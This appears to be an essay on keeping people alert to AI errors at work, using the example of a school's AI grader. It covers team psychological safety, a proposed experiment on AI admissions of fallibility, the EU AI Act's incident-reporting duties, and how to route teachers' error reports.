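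Admissions of fallibility may work better coming from a person than from the AI. *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team* (Seth and Edmondson, 2026), an article for managers, argues that AI errors create "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence in both the AI's output and their own judgement. A team can ask a colleague what she was thinking when she made a mistake, but an AI's lack of transparency makes it harder for the team to work out what happened and who is accountable. Seth and Edmondson recommend that leaders treat introducing AI as something for the team to learn about, show their own fallibility and curiosity, and set up procedures for handling failures.

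This is professional advice rather than a test of whether the advice works, but it fits the differences between leaders and machines. A head could tell her staff, "I approved four wrong marks last week because I assumed the grader had read the diagrams." Her admission shows teachers what went wrong, and it comes from the person whose reaction they fear.

### An experiment that would answer the question

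A direct test would vary what an AI teammate admits and count the errors that people catch and report. Researchers could give teams the same AI answers, with the same errors, and randomly assign each team to one of four versions:

- The AI gives its answers and never mentions that it can be wrong.
- The AI adds jokes and stories but no admissions.
- The AI admits past mistakes and present doubts, without the jokes.
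- The AI admits nothing, but the team's human leader describes mistakes she has made in using it.

The two middle versions would separate admissions from friendliness, which the robot experiments combined. The last version would show whether an admission works better when it comes from someone with authority. Some of the errors should be ones the AI doesn't admit, because those are the errors the team needs people to catch.

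Before each discussion, people should privately mark any answers they doubt. Researchers can then compare these private doubts with what people tell the team and what they report to someone outside it who could fix the AI. Without this comparison, an AI's admission of fallibility could appear to improve oversight because people talk more, even if they are watching less carefully for errors.

| | No admission | AI admits mistakes |
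|---|---|---|
| AI errors in the test | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that someone privately doubts | 50 | 30 |
| Errors that someone reports | 20 | 25 |
| Share of doubted errors reported | 40% | 83% |

In this made-up result, the admission doubles people's willingness to report the errors they notice but makes them notice far fewer, so the number of reports rises by only a quarter. An organisation with these figures should try to keep that willingness while finding another way to make people check for errors. The researchers should also count false challenges.

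This test needs many more teams than the robot experiments had. Suppose each team sees eight errors, the researchers want to detect a rise in the reporting rate from 50% to 60%, and results within a team are as alike as one person's judgements were in the earlier sample-size example. Each version then needs about 116 teams, compared with Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues' 17 or 18. Four versions with three-person teams would take about 1,400 people. That is a lot for a laboratory with one robot, but Yan and colleagues ran 572 groups online in about a month.

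### Where a reported error goes

Suppose a teacher notices that the AI grader marks down correct answers when pupils use an unfamiliar method. If she tells the grader, it may correct that pupil's mark. If she tells a colleague, both their classes benefit. The school's AI coordinator can warn every teacher, but only the company that makes the grader can fix it for all schools.

An error report can get lost at each handover. The teacher has to tell the coordinator, who has to tell the company's support desk, which has to tell the engineers. If each passes on 70% of the errors they learn about, only about a third of the errors that teachers notice will reach the engineers. A feedback button that sends the exercise, the mark and the teacher's correction directly to the company would avoid two of these handovers. The school should also get a copy so that it can warn its other teachers.

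European law covers part of this route. The AI Act calls the company that develops or sells a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, which would probably include an AI grader because Annex III of the Act lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes.

| Who must act | What has happened | Whom they must tell | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
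| Deployer | Normal use may present a risk | The provider or distributor, and the authorities | Without undue delay (and stop using the system) |
| Deployer | A serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| Provider | A serious incident | The national authority | 15 days at most |
| Provider | A death | The national authority | 10 days at most |
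| Provider | A serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals | The national authority | 2 days at most |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties, and *Article 73* sets out the provider's. A provider should report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits in the table are the latest dates allowed. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It then has to investigate and correct the problem, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

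The ordinary 15-day limit starts when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A school that spends a week deciding whether to mention a problem could therefore use up nearly half of the provider's time.

Most AI errors will never count as serious incidents. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the AI must have directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One unfair mark from an AI grader would not normally qualify, but consistently marking down disabled pupils might, because it could breach their right not to suffer discrimination.

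Below that threshold, deployers must still monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider, who must collect and review experience from use. This is the legal route for reporting ordinary errors, but organisations decide which ones to pass on. Aviation's reporting system deliberately collects near misses before anyone gets hurt. The AI Act has a slightly similar arrangement for general-purpose models it classes as carrying systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a report template for these models that asks for patterns connected to a serious incident, including data on near misses. But the provider fills it in only after a serious incident has occurred.

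The EU AI Act page lists Article 73, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, as applying from 2 August 2026. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, along with the deployer's duties, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The reporting duty has little to apply to until those rules start, so it will probably affect providers only from the later dates. This is an interpretation, and a company that has a serious incident before then should take legal advice.

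A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will have to follow them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A state school that buys a grader in 2026 might therefore use it for years before the rules apply.

In the meantime, organisations such as schools and hospitals could adapt the European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents to cover less serious ones (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). By September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems in use, with a voluntary template.

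### When the AI files its own reports

An AI that reports its own errors could send those reports straight to the coordinator or the provider. Errors would then be reported even when people were too afraid or embarrassed to report them, forgot to, or didn't notice them. But people might stop reporting errors themselves because they assume the AI will do it.

Suppose teachers report 30 of every 100 errors. The school then switches on automatic reports from the grader, which cover 20 of the 100. If teachers go on reporting 30% of the rest, the school hears about 44 errors. If they report only 10% of the rest because they assume the grader has already reported anything important, the school hears about 28, slightly fewer than before. Oversight would still seem to have improved, because the dashboard would show the new automatic reports.

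The missing reports would also be the most valuable, because they would cover errors that the grader made but did not detect. Human reports therefore complement automatic ones, even when the automatic ones outnumber them.

Automatic reports could also crowd out human ones, especially if most of them are false confessions. If reports from six teachers arrive in the same inbox as a couple of hundred automatic ones, the coordinator may miss the teachers' reports, and teachers who get no reply may not report next time. She should keep the two kinds of report in separate lists and read the teachers' first.

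The legal duties fall on providers and deployers, so an automatic report doesn't fulfill those duties unless it reaches the right people in time. An unread report could even create a problem, because an authority might ask whether the company was already aware of a serious incident that had been in its log for three weeks. Companies that switch on automatic reports should decide who reads them and how soon.

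### Choices for a team

The manager should be the first to admit mistakes. Before teachers start using the grader, the head can try it on some exercises, approve a few marks too quickly and tell the staff what she missed. She should repeat this from time to time with real mistakes, because one admission at a training day is easy to forget. The grader's own admissions can then stick to facts about its errors. They don't need jokes or stories, whose effect on error catching these experiments did not measure.

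Someone other than the person who chose the AI should receive the reports. In a small school, that might be a deputy head, or a teacher at a neighbouring school if the two schools handle each other's reports. The AI grader should show this person's name beside each mark, so that a teacher who disagrees knows whom to tell and doesn't have to dispute the mark with the AI.

The school should protect people who report late. It could offer limited immunity, similar to what pilots get, to a teacher who reports that marks she approved were wrong. It should also promise not to use the grader's warnings as evidence against her. The promise shouldn't cover someone who deliberately approves marks unread, but it has to cover ordinary lapses or it will protect almost nobody.

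Teachers also need to know what counts as a reportable error. If they are told only to "report any problems", they have to guess, and many will decide that one wrong mark is too trivial. The school could ask teachers to report every mark they change by two points or more, and every case in which the grader misread the pupil's work. If the form fills in the exercise and the original mark automatically, a report should take less than a minute.

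A team that wants more disagreement can assign someone to disagree. Each week, a different teacher could take ten of the grader's marks and argue they are wrong. Her colleagues would know she was playing a part, unlike the people who met a contrarian AI without being told. An AI could play the same part if everyone knew what it was, though the school should check that it finds real errors and doesn't just make meetings unpleasant.

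Finally, the coordinator should answer every human report within a few days, even if the answer is that the mark was right. Once a month she can tell all the teachers what their colleagues found, what the company has fixed and what it hasn't. If an error is still there after three months, she should say so and tell teachers to mark those exercises themselves.
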